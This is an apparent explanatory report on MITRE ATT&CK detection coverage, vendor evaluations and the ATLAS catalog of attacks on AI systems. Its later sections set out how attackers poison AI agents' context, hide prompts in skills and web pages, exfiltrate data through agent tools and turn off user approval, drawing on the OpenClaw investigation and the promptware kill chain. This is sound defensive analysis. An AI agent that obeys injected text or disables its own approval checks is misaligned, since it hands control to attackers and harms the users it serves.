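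D3 Security remarked that no adversary changed their behavior on the day version 19 came out. Defenders still had to update the old labels on their detection rules. Elastic, a software company whose security product uses ATT&CK labels, published the guide *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* for customers who had written their own rules. If a company counts its detections by tactic, its figures from before and after April will also differ, even if its defenses are the same.

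An earlier change was more serious because it filled a gap, whereas the split of Defense Evasion only rearranged actions already in the catalog. ATT&CK had no tactic for destroying data or disrupting systems until MITRE added Impact in 2019, although attackers had wiped tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. MITRE had built its list of goals around groups that steal information, so the public catalog lacked a known goal of other attackers for four years. This is evidence that a short, sensible-looking list of goals can be incomplete, particularly when it is applied to a new kind of attacker.

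### Criticisms and replies

*MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reviews 417 papers that apply, extend or compare ATT&CK. Several criticisms of how the catalog is organized recur in this review and others.

One criticism of ATT&CK is that its level of detail is uneven. Some of the early techniques were very broad, while others described a single trick. The security company Tripwire called for a more principled structure in place of ad hoc content, and warned that the catalog might have critical gaps because MITRE did not intend it to be exhaustive. MITRE agreed that the level of detail was uneven and introduced sub-techniques in 2020 largely to correct this. They only partly did so, since two-thirds of the techniques in the version that Saha and colleagues studied had no sub-techniques, and Strom and colleagues concede that some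 techniques do not divide naturally.

Jiang and colleagues report that the categories are often too general for industrial control systems (ICS). MITRE has since begun to address this. Version 19 added sub-techniques to the ICS matrix. For example, it grouped default passwords and passwords written into a device's software under a new technique, Insecure Credentials.

ATT&CK's records of real attacks also mix levels of detail. *How hard can it be?* (2024), a study that turns ATT&CK campaigns into formal models, found that the entry for the Wocao campaign lists both Valid Accounts and its sub-technique Domain Accounts as ways of getting in. Under MITRE's rules, an analyst should use the broader label only when a report is too vague for the narrower one. A reader would have to go back to the reports to tell whether the two labels refer to two separate events, one of them poorly described, or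 to the same event recorded twice.

Another criticism is that one technique can belong to several tactics. Process Injection, for example, can hide malicious code or give it the higher privileges of the program it runs in. MITRE does this on purpose, treating tactics as tags, because attackers use one method for different ends. But a log records the action and not the goal, which can leave the tactic unclear. Strom and colleagues give the example of deleting files, which belongs under one tactic if the intruder is removing traces and under Impact if the aim is to destroy data. The technique can be uncertain too, since *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) points out that closely related techniques often rely on the same low-level operations. Jiang and colleagues describe matching real events to techniques as subjective and prone to bias. The same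 problem arises when an AI agent deletes files, and its goal may be harder to guess than a human intruder's.

The matrix also does not put techniques in order. *How hard can it be?* illustrates this with an imaginary campaign whose attackers sent some emails with malicious attachments and others with malicious links. The catalog would list both techniques under Initial Access but would not show whether the attackers needed both or only one, which matters to a defender who can block only attachments. Al-Sada, Sadighian and Oligeri (2023), in *MITRE ATT&CK: State of the Art and Way Forward*, suggest research into which techniques must come before others, how attacks develop over time and how likely each step is.

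MITRE addresses this mostly outside the matrix. The *2025 Impact Report* of its Center for Threat-Informed Defense includes the third version of Attack Flow, a format analysts can use to draw how the steps of a particular attack follow from one another. Within the catalog, the 2020 data model has fields for the permissions and system conditions that a technique requires. An analyst can use these fields to infer part of what must have happened earlier, but they don't record which technique the intruder used to meet the conditions.

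ATT&CK also does not show how often attackers use each technique. Saha and colleagues found that Malicious File, in which the victim opens a harmful file, was the entry linked to the most groups, at 79. That figure comes from published reports, so it leaves out unreported attacks, and it counts a group that used the technique once the same as one that uses it every day. Strom and colleagues recognize that data from unpublished incidents could show how common each technique is.

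The same study shows that behavior is often a poor way to identify an attacker, even though it may be the hardest thing for an attacker to change, as Bianco's Pyramid of Pain holds. Only 52 of the 152 groups had a technique that ATT&CK linked to no other group, and some of those techniques probably looked unique only because reporting was thin. For instance, ATT&CK linked Network Denial of Service, a common way of flooding a network with traffic, only to APT28. Programs were more distinctive, with 111 groups having at least one to themselves. MITRE had already advised against attributing an attack based on techniques alone.

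Widespread use is weak evidence that ATT&CK makes defenders more successful. Roy and colleagues found a lack of studies that evaluate how well it supports intrusion detection in real settings. Most of the tests that Jiang and colleagues describe took place in controlled environments, with prepared data or simulated attacks based on ATT&CK itself. A detector can do well in such a test and still miss an intruder whose methods are not in the catalog.

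## Measuring detection coverage against ATT&CK

Security teams often summarize their monitoring as detection coverage, the share of ATT&CK techniques that their rules or products can detect. Vendors advertise this percentage, consultants audit it, and insurers may start using it to set premiums. Its meaning depends on what a team counts as detecting a technique.

### Building a coverage map

A detection rule searches records of activity on an organization's computers and raises an alert when it finds a match. For example, one rule for the monitoring product Carbon Black raises an alert when someone clears a log with the Windows program wevtutil.exe, except in a few common harmless cases. Its ATT&CK tag is T1070, Indicator Removal, because intruders clear logs to remove traces of what they did.

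To build a coverage map, a team collects the tags of all its rules and colors every technique in the matrix that has at least one rule. It then reports the share of techniques it has colored:

technique coverage = techniques with at least one rule ÷ techniques in the catalog

One rule is enough to color a cell, but attackers may have many ways of carrying out the technique. Imagine a catalog of 10 techniques with four known procedures each, 40 in all. A team has one rule for each of eight techniques, so its technique coverage is 8 out of 10, or 80%. If each rule catches only one procedure, counting by procedure gives a much lower figure:

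procedure coverage = known procedures that some rule catches ÷ known procedures = 8 ÷ 40 = 20%

Suppose another team concentrates on two techniques and catches all four procedures of each. It also catches 8 of the 40 procedures, but its technique coverage is 20%, so the map makes the team with 80% look four times as well protected. A team that wants a better-looking map therefore has a reason to write one easy rule for every empty cell and neglect the cells it has already colored.

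Procedure coverage is hard to calculate in practice. ATT&CK records only the procedures in reports MITRE has accepted, and attackers can always devise new ones, so nobody knows the total number of procedures to divide by.

### How much of the matrix products cover

The most detailed independent study of coverage is *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* by Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) at the University of Illinois. They examined rules for detecting suspicious activity on individual computers from three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, and from Sigma, a public collection that volunteers write. They copied the rules in October 2022, left out those without ATT&CK tags, and compared the rest with the 191 techniques in version 11 of the Enterprise matrix. They ignored sub-techniques because the vendors seldom tagged them.

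| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged rules | 867 | 911 | 473 | 2,195 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 105 | 100 | 92 | 151 |
| Technique coverage | 55% | 52% | 48% | 79% |
| Coverage by rules rated "high" or above | 46% (severity) | 25% (risk) | 26% (risk) | 62% (criticality) |

The last row uses the rule authors' ratings. Severity is the damage an attack could do, while risk also accounts for how likely an alert is to mean an attack. The ratings differ between products, so the row is a poor way to rank the products, but it shows how much of each map depends on rules whose alerts analysts would probably check last. One Splunk rule matches any use of curl or wget, two ordinary commands for downloading files. Splunk gives it a confidence score of 10 out of 100 and a risk score of 1. The coverage formula counts it as much toward the technique Ingress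 Tool Transfer as it would an excellent rule.

All three commercial products lacked rules for 53 of the 191 techniques. Three of the researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques to work out why, sometimes assigning more than one reason. They judged the suggested detection methods ineffective for 21 techniques, and MITRE said the same about 14 of those. Thirteen involved targets that the products don't monitor, such as cloud servers. Eight took place on third-party sites, for example when an attacker reads about a company on social media. The researchers could not explain the missing rules for two techniques.

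Many of the gaps are therefore sensible. A vendor could fill some of them with rules that match ordinary activity, but its customers would get more false alarms. For the same reason, it is risky to choose products by their coverage maps. The three commercial products together cover 138 techniques, or 72%, so a consultant could tell a company with one product to buy another. A second product would fill in more of the company's map without necessarily catching more attacks.

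### Different labels for the same threat

Virkud and colleagues also tested whether the products use the tags the same way. They searched the commercial rules for the names of particular threats, such as malicious programs, hacking groups and numbered vulnerabilities, and found 191. Of these threats, 37 appeared in the rules of at least two products, and nine appeared in the rules of all three.

For 19 of the 37 threats, no two products shared a technique tag. The products agreed completely on one threat. Of the 296 technique tags across all the threats, they agreed on 37, or 12.5%. They tagged the criminal group FIN7 with 14 different techniques and agreed on none of them.

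These figures exaggerate the disagreement over identical behavior, because a group like FIN7 does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different parts of an attack. The researchers acknowledge this and give cases in which the rules clearly overlap. For example, Elastic and Splunk each had a rule to detect when someone runs nslookup.exe, a Windows program that looks up internet addresses, with certain options. The rules were almost the same, but Splunk's included one more option. Elastic tagged its rule as Application Layer Protocol, under Command and Control, and Splunk tagged its own as Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, under Exfiltration. An analyst using Elastic might conclude that the intruder was communicating with a captured machine, while one using Splunk might conclude that the intruder was stealing data.

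Both labels are defensible, because attackers can use such lookups for either purpose. When the researchers presented their results to MITRE, one staff member argued that diverse labels might be a good thing. Virkud and colleagues agree that experienced analysts can cope with them when using ATT&CK to explain an alert. But diverse labels are a problem for coverage figures, because two products that detect the same event may mark different cells of the ATT&CK matrix as covered.

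Software can make tagging more consistent. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (2025) uses language models to suggest techniques for a rule. One step identifies the type of data the rule examines, such as commands typed on a computer, and uses ATT&CK's links between data and techniques to discard unlikely candidates. Better tags would make maps easier to compare, but they wouldn't increase the number of procedures each rule catches.

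### Measurements since the 2022 rules

More recent studies measure different things, so they do not show whether the coverage of commercial products has risen. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) follows 2,355 Sigma rules through nine years of revisions. The 2,127 rules with at least one technique tag cover 329 techniques in total. This count cannot be compared with the 151 techniques that Virkud and colleagues counted, because it must include sub-techniques. Without them, even the current matrix has only 227 techniques.

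The study is about exclusions, the exceptions that people add to a rule to stop false alarms. An exclusion can let an attack through, but the rule keeps its tag, so the technique's cell on the coverage map stays colored. If a hundred other rules cover the same technique, one of them may still catch the attack, but if there are no others, the technique goes undetected. A team can show this risk by marking the techniques on its map that depend on a single rule.

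*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) selects 42 techniques that hospitals and other healthcare organizations should detect first. Sigma had rules for only 12 of them (29%), and Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that imitate attacks, had tests for 43%. Measuring coverage of the techniques that matter most to one industry is more useful than measuring coverage of the whole matrix, but the result depends on how the study chose its 42 techniques.

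The same study also uses "detection coverage" to mean the average number of data sources that ATT&CK lists for a tactic's techniques. The averages range from 0.67 for Reconnaissance, which the study calls low, to 5.0 for Exfiltration, which it calls strong. A technique with five listed data sources may still have no detection rule, so readers have to check whether a coverage figure counts rules, tests or data sources.

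### MITRE's product evaluations

A coverage map shows what rule writers meant to detect, while MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations test how products respond when someone carries out an attack. The program has run since 2018, and vendors choose whether to take part.

Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how MITRE prepares a test. Analysts select a real hacking group and study public reports, malware samples and the group's methods. A second team builds the tools and a network for an imaginary victim, and plans an intrusion from the break-in to the data theft. A third team works out what a product should detect at each step and which records would show it. MITRE then runs the attack against each vendor's product.

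Vendors get more warning in MITRE's evaluations than a company gets before a real intrusion. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluations a kind of open-book test, because MITRE announces the threat beforehand and vendors can adjust their products during the test. However, MITRE's technical lead, Lex Crumpton, pointed out in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that vendors do not know which techniques MITRE will choose from the published scope.

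In the 2022 round, MITRE graded the detection of each small step on a five-level scale. Suppose the step is copying passwords from the memory of lsass.exe, the Windows login process:

| Grade | What the product reports |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Telemetry | A record that a program read the memory, without an alarm |
| General | An alarm that something malicious happened |
| Tactic | An alarm that someone is trying to steal credentials |
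| Technique | An alarm that identifies OS Credential Dumping |

MITRE also noted when an alarm came late or appeared only after the vendor had changed the product's settings. In separate protection tests, products could block the attack, and MITRE recorded the step at which they did.

MITRE publishes its evaluation results without ranking the products, so vendors can choose a flattering way of counting. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, reanalyzed the four rounds from 2018 to 2022, with about 16,400 detections by 37 vendors. They found that the security company CrowdStrike had claimed 100% coverage of the 20 steps in the 2020 round. Its product had recorded 152 of the 174 smaller steps that made up those 20, and had raised an alarm for 64.

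| Counting rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Large steps detected, as CrowdStrike counted them | 20 of 20, or 100% |
| Small steps with any record | 152 of 174, or 87% |
| Recorded small steps with an alarm | 64 of 152, or 42% |
| All small steps with an alarm | 64 of 174, or 37% |

All four figures describe the same product in the same test. Other vendors made similar claims. Investigators can later use a record that raised no alarm, but it does not alert anyone during the attack.

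Shen and colleagues also object that MITRE grades each step separately. They diagrammed how the steps in the 2022 attacks depended on one another. In one attack, a Windows program loaded a malicious file that carried out most of what followed. A product that missed this event would have trouble connecting the later steps to the break-in. Missing a less important file would matter little, but it would lower a count of detected steps by the same amount.

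In the 2022 round, 25 of the 30 products did record enough to connect the steps into a complete chain on the computers they supported. They were less reliable at blocking attacks. Of the 22 products in the protection tests, 21 blocked an attack that began with a malicious Word document, but only 12 blocked a short test in which the attacker copied data from the disk and the Windows registry, something administrators also do. MITRE had run those steps as part of a longer attack in the detection test, but the protection test left out the steps that came before them. Shen and colleagues infer that products need evidence from several steps before they can safely intervene.

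The evaluations are also a poor record of progress from year to year. MITRE emulates different groups each time, and it has changed the grades and the way it counts detections. A product's score can rise because the product improved, because the attack was easier for it to detect, or because MITRE counted differently.

### Why vendors withdrew

The number of participants fell from 30 in 2022 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would skip that year's round, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three gave similar reasons, with SentinelOne (2025) saying that it wanted to put its product and engineering resources elsewhere. Poor results are unlikely to explain every departure, because Palo Alto Networks reported technique-level detections for 100% of the steps in the two previous rounds.

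Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) gives MITRE's account. Its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, acknowledged that the test takes a lot of vendors' time and that MITRE may have made it too hard. MITRE had also stopped holding a yearly forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater" that used up huge company resources for publicity. CrowdStrike still took part in 2025.

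The trouble had grown in 2024, when MITRE added harmless background activity and began recording how many alerts each product produced. MITRE wanted a more realistic test, because a product that raises an alarm about everything would score well on detection but be useless in practice. According to Techzine, some vendors responded with settings that no customer could tolerate, which turned much of the harmless activity into alerts. Some results also depended on success at an earlier step, so a product could be penalized twice for one missed alert. Two-thirds of the participants detected less than half of the steps.

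The 2025 round imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that specializes in deceiving employees, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. According to MITRE, it was the first round to include attacks in cloud services. The average result was close to 100%, compared with 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023. Products may have improved, but vendors who expected to do badly may also have stayed away. SecurityWeek quoted a warning that vendors who claim 100% have probably shown only part of their results, used unrealistic settings or treated the evaluation as a competition.

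In March, MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) advertised a unified scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results" as changes for the 2026 round. Common scoring would make it harder for vendors to present 37% as 100%, though they could still decline to take part.

On September 15, 2026, the British testing company SE Labs announced PIVOT, a competitor to MITRE's evaluations, with Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos among the participants. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that all the vendors that had publicly joined had previously taken part in MITRE's evaluations. SE Labs follows each attack from start to finish and records whether a product stops it before serious harm or detects it but lets the intruder continue. Analysts from the research firms Gartner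 and Forrester check the evidence before publication, and SE Labs expects to release the results in January 2027. SE Labs also ran a private pilot and says it will publish the full results of all vendors in PIVOT 27. This would prevent vendors from withdrawing after a bad result, which matters as much for a fair comparison as the scoring does.

### Detection strategies and scores for rules

MITRE also introduced detection strategies in version 18 of the catalog, in October 2025, to give defenders more to work with than a technique's name. Each strategy contains analytics, which give the detection logic for a particular platform, such as Windows or Linux, along with the records to collect and the values each organization has to adjust. For example, a strategy for password theft from lsass.exe could look for unusual programs reading that process's memory, and its Windows analytic would specify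 which events show this.

According to MITRE, version 20 has 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics for the Enterprise matrix. That is about one strategy for each of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques, and two or three analytics per strategy. The strategies for mobile phones now account for how little security software can observe on Android and iOS. A team can use the analytics to check whether it collects the necessary records, which a tag on a rule does not show. It could also count the analytics it has deployed. This would be a stricter measure than technique coverage, but it would not show how many procedures the team can detect, because one analytic may catch several procedures and miss others.

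Summiting the Pyramid, a method from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, scores how hard a rule is to evade. It uses five levels, which adapt Bianco's Pyramid of Pain:

1. Values that attackers can change easily, such as file names and internet addresses.
2. Features of a tool that the attacker brings along.
3. Features of a tool already on the victim's computer.
4. Behavior that some ways of carrying out the technique have in common.
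5. Behavior that the technique cannot do without.

A rule that detects a password-stealing program by its file name scores 1, while one that detects an action every such program must perform scores much higher. If a rule requires several conditions, its weakest condition limits the score, because the attacker only has to avoid one of them. The method also rates the data source, because records from the operating system's core are harder for an attacker to bypass than those from an ordinary application.

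A team can use these scores to distinguish two rules that color the same cell. The scores do not measure how often a rule catches real attackers, and a rule that is hard to evade may still raise too many false alarms.

Other practitioners want to make procedures the basic unit. At MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* (2025), according to its program, Billy Purnell of Lloyds Banking Group proposed a common format for describing procedures and a searchable database of them. Detection rules work at the level of procedures, because they match particular commands, files and connections. A database of procedures would let a team calculate a figure more like the 20% in the toy example. Virkud and colleagues caution that even this figure would be flawed if the list of procedures came from ATT&CK, since MITRE does not try to collect them all.

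### When the catalog changes but the rules do not

A coverage percentage also depends on how MITRE divides attacker behavior into techniques. The toy catalog had 10 techniques, eight of them covered by one rule each. If its editors rearrange the same 40 procedures, the percentage changes without any change in the rules:

| Change to the catalog | Covered | Total | Technique coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
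| No change | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Split an uncovered technique into three | 8 | 12 | 67% |
| Split a covered technique into three, with its rule fitting only one | 8 | 12 | 67% |
| Merge the two uncovered techniques | 8 | 9 | 89% |
| Merge two covered techniques | 7 | 9 | 78% |

In every row the rules catch the same 8 of 40 procedures. Adding techniques to ATT&CK can also change the coverage percentage when the rules stay the same. Carbon Black's rules covered 105 of the 191 techniques in version 11, or 55%. If all those tags remained valid and Carbon Black wrote no new rules, the same 105 would be 46% of the 227 techniques in version 20.

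Renumbering can distort the figures further. When version 19 split Defense Evasion, it also merged the technique Impair Defenses and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools. Elastic warns customers that their own rules do not appear on its coverage grid until their outdated tags are updated. The rules can still raise alerts in the meantime. MITRE also reused the old number of Defense Evasion for the new tactic Stealth, so a search for that number can return older alerts about disabled antivirus software together with newer ones about hiding. To compare coverage over time, a team has to recalculate its earlier figures with the current version of the catalog, or calculate its new figures with the old version.

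### What a coverage figure can support

A careful coverage claim includes the version of ATT&CK, the number of techniques and the counting rule. For example, a company could say that its active rules have tags for 105 of 191 techniques in version 11, or that a product raised an alarm for 64 of 174 steps in a particular test. Neither figure is the chance of detecting the next attack, because attackers use some techniques far more than others, a rule may miss the procedure they choose, and the catalog may not include the technique.

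Buyers often treat coverage as a measure of security. A company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". The researchers report that MITRE advises users not to treat the matrix as a checklist to complete, or to declare success when they have covered a technique. MITRE also stresses that techniques are not equally important.

A coverage map is more useful for deciding what to examine next. An empty cell may mean that the team has no way to detect the technique, that another rule detects it under a different label, or that the team is not in a position to observe it. Someone has to check which is true. For a colored cell, the team can test several procedures for the technique in a safe environment and see which ones raise an alarm. Techniques that attackers often use against similar organizations are a sensible place to start.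 Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argued at the 2025 conference that attackers have relied on largely the same small set of techniques for years. If that is right, a team may gain more by testing many procedures for a few common techniques than by filling in the rest of the matrix.

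## MITRE ATLAS: a catalog of attacks on AI systems

MITRE keeps a separate catalog for attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). It has the same layout as ATT&CK, but MITRE accepts weaker evidence for its entries.

### From the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix to ATLAS

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of attacks on machine learning (ML) systems. MITRE built it with Microsoft and other industry partners, according to BUBT, a university in Bangladesh. MITRE published it under its present name in 2021, when chatbots and agents were not yet in wide use. Of two case studies that MITRE added in October 2021, one concerns neural networks that detect malware, and the other concerns backdoors in the models inside mobile apps.

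That month's version had 16 tactics, 14 of which MITRE (2021) had imported from ATT&CK. The July 2026 data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), also has 16 tactics, and 14 have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are unique to ATLAS. In AI Model Access, an attacker gains a way to use or study the model, such as a public interface, a copy of its files or a product that runs on it. In AI Attack Staging, the attacker prepares the attack, for example by training a substitute model and testing deceptive inputs on it. Some of this preparation happens where the defender can't see it, as weaponization does in the Lockheed Martin kill chain.

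MITRE seems to have dropped some of the borrowed tactics and restored them later. The file dates ten of the borrowed tactics to January 2022, Privilege Escalation and Credential Access to October 2023, Command and Control to April 2024, and Lateral Movement to October 2025. In its description of Lateral Movement, MITRE calls AI agents valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

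The two catalogs have also diverged. ATLAS still had a Defense Evasion tactic in July 2026, three months after MITRE split that tactic in ATT&CK. The ATLAS tactic's cross-reference to ATT&CK uses the number that now belongs to the Stealth tactic, although some of the ATLAS techniques for evading defenses involve disabling them.

ATLAS has no pages for groups, software or campaigns. Trend Micro's *MITRE ATLASとは何か?* (2025), a Japanese guide to the catalog, explains that ATLAS has case studies instead, some of which name the attackers and their programs. Each case study presents one attack as a series of steps in order, which the matrix doesn't show.

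### Growth since 2021

The October 2021 figures come from MITRE's release notes of that month, and the September 2025 figures come from its notes on version 5.0.0. The February 2026 figures come from LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS*, and the May figures come from a copy of MITRE's data file in *mitre atlas*.

| Version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
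| 2.2.0, October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| 5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 5.4.0, February 2026 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| 2026.05, May 2026 | 16 | 101 | Not stated | Not stated |

The February figures are uncertain. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques for version 5.1.0, released in November 2025, and says that version 5.4.0 added more. MITRE created three more techniques in June and July 2026, which would bring the total to 104 if it removed none. The training organization EC-Council gave a total of 170 in August, which probably includes sub-techniques.

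Between September and May, the number of techniques in ATLAS rose by about half, much faster than ATT&CK has grown in recent years. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, for more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. MITRE now also updates ATLAS every month. ATLAS has also grown because it accepts researchers' demonstrations as evidence, which can lead to a new entry before any criminal has tried the attack.

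### Grading the evidence

MITRE generally adds a technique to ATT&CK only after attackers have used it. For ATLAS it also draws on "realistic demonstrations from AI red teams and security groups", in the description that Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS* reproduces. A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Since version 5.0.0, MITRE has given each technique one of three maturity grades:

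- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: a red team exercise or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic system that uses AI.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

ATT&CK makes only rare exceptions for techniques without evidence that attackers have used them, but ATLAS includes them routinely. This makes sense for new technology. Companies have only recently given AI agents access to their email and files, so there has been little time for attacks to happen, be noticed and be reported publicly. If MITRE waited for reports of real attacks, ATLAS would have few entries about agents, even though attackers could already read how to carry out published techniques.

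A count of ATLAS techniques mixes laboratory results with crimes, so a company that can detect 60% of the entries may have covered mostly attacks that nobody has carried out. Cunningham and Dotter report that the ATLAS website now has a maturity filter, so the company can at least count each maturity grade separately.

A grade also depends on what someone could observe. In the July 2026 file, searching preprint repositories for research on a victim's AI is graded Demonstrated, while searching journals and conference proceedings for it is only Feasible. Reading a published paper is easy, but it leaves no trace on the victim's computers, so a defender would rarely learn of it. A grade doesn't show how common a technique is, because a single incident is enough for Realized.

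### Techniques for attacking agents

Many of the entries on agents come from Zenity, a company that sells security products for agents. Earlier in 2025, MITRE had added eight techniques and four sub-techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix. Most concern retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents and adds them to the text the model reads. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes the accompanying case study, in which an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot for a supplier's bank details. Copilot answers with the attacker's account number and cites genuine-looking files.

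In fall 2025, MITRE and Zenity added seven techniques and seven sub-techniques specifically for agents, and more followed in 2026. They cover attacks on four parts of an agent.

An agent's context is the text its model reads before choosing a step. In AI Agent Context Poisoning, an attacker inserts text into this context that changes what the agent does later. Text that enters the agent's long-term memory can affect future conversations, while text that enters only one thread affects just that thread, which can continue over several sessions.

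Attackers can also use an agent's tools. If an agent can send email or update customer records, an attacker can use it to send stolen data out in what looks like a normal message or record. ATLAS lists this as Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. A technique from early 2026 covers using tools to destroy data. Two other techniques involve poisoning. In one, an attacker puts harmful content where a tool will fetch it. In the other, the attacker alters the tool itself, including its description, so that every later use serves the attacker.

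An agent's configuration determines which tools and data it can use and which events start it, such as an incoming email. An attacker who discovers these settings learns what the agent could do on the attacker's behalf. Changes to the settings outlast any single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration file.

The fourth part is credentials, for which ATLAS has three techniques. An attacker can search for passwords and keys in the documents that a RAG database has indexed, in the agent's configuration, or in sources that the agent's tools can read, such as email and code repositories.

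A few additions from early 2026 do not fit these groups. AI Agent Clickbait covers web pages designed to make a browsing agent click a link or copy harmful code. Zenity illustrates it with a hypothetical purchasing agent. AI Service API is illustrated by a real case, a backdoor called SesameOp that received commands through an OpenAI programming interface. The attacker used the AI service as cover rather than attacking it.

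Very few of these entries describe a defect. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be doing what its maker intended, and the defender has to decide when to allow both. The entries came from the matrix that Zenity based on its own research and other published work, so ATLAS best covers the attacks that researchers have thought of trying.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks across a user's applications and accounts without continuous supervision. Users can extend it with "skills", which are add-ons that other people write and share through a public registry. On February 9, 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks on OpenClaw.

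| Date | How the attacker gets in | What the attacker does next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 25 | Opens a control page that the owner left exposed to the internet | Reads credentials in the configuration file and gives the agent orders by chat | Full control of the container, the closed-off area in which the agent runs |
| January 26 | Publishes a skill with a hidden prompt | Waits for a user's agent to follow the prompt | The attacker's code runs on the user's computer |
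| February 1 | Gets a user to open a malicious link | Changes the agent's configuration to turn off requests for the user's approval | Commands run directly on the computer, outside the container |
| February 3 | Hides instructions in a web page | Imitates the agent's control signals, then plants instructions in its future system prompts | The agent takes further orders from the attacker's server |

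The four cases that MITRE calls incidents were all findings or demonstrations by security researchers, but they were realistic. One researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages belonging to real users, and the poisoned skill passed 4,000 downloads within an hour after the researchers exploited weaknesses in an interface to make it look trustworthy. When MITRE added the publishing of poisoned agent tools to ATLAS in July, it graded the technique Realized and cited a report titled "ClawdBot Skills Just Ganked Your Crypto" (ClawdBot was an earlier name for OpenClaw).

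MITRE mapped the attacks to 14 techniques under nine tactics. For each technique, it identified the weakness in OpenClaw and usually gave a maturity grade and some mitigations. For AI Agent Context Poisoning, for example, the weakness was that OpenClaw stored text from web pages, the user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry date. MITRE's suggested mitigations included protecting the memory and separating the component that reads untrusted material from the one that takes powerful actions.

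MITRE counted seven of the techniques as new and "unique to OpenClaw", but did not mark which seven. At least seven of the 14 had already appeared in the material from Zenity, including changing an agent's configuration and destroying data with its tools. Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application, in which instructions reach the agent through search results, messages or skills, has no counterpart there. MITRE also found that researchers or attackers had used all of the techniques elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with "unique", but it means that measures against attacks on OpenClaw should also help defend other agents.

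MITRE drew the attack paths from the investigation as a graph and found that prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration came up repeatedly. Prompt injection means giving a model text that it wrongly treats as instructions to follow. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls these recurring steps "chokepoint techniques" because blocking one could stop several attacks.

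In three of the four attacks, those of January 25, January 26 and February 3, the attacker needed the agent to obey an instruction and then use a powerful tool. Requiring the user's approval before each use of such a tool could have stopped all three, as long as the user read the requests carefully. In the attack of February 1, the attacker turned approval off. The approval requirement therefore has to be set where neither the agent nor anyone controlling it can change it. MITRE had no mitigation for configuration changes and listed that entry as "Still Under Investigation". Four demonstrations are a small sample, and the steps they share may partly reflect which attacks interest researchers.

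OpenClaw's maintainers have since used ATLAS to draft their own list of threats. The list, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, covers the agent, its connections to messaging services and the marketplace for skills.

### The promptware kill chain

MITRE's graph shows the routes attackers took through one product. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general order of stages for attacks that begin with a prompt. It defines "promptware" as prompts that behave like malware by abusing an application's language model, data and permissions.

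When people began discussing prompt injection in 2022, they compared it to SQL injection, the attack on databases through web forms. Both attacks work because a system mixes instructions with data. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by keeping the two apart, but language models offer no equally reliable way to do so. A prompt injection can also affect anything the application has permission to use, while an SQL injection usually affects one database.

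Brodt and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as the attacker's way in, followed by six more stages at which a defender might still stop the attack. They applied the chain to 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column gives the number of cases in their data that included each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | 36 |
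| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something it should refuse | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt makes the model find out which files and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text stays in memory or in documents that the application will read again | 17 |
| Command and control | The application repeatedly fetches new orders from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
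| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, runs code or causes other harm | 36 |

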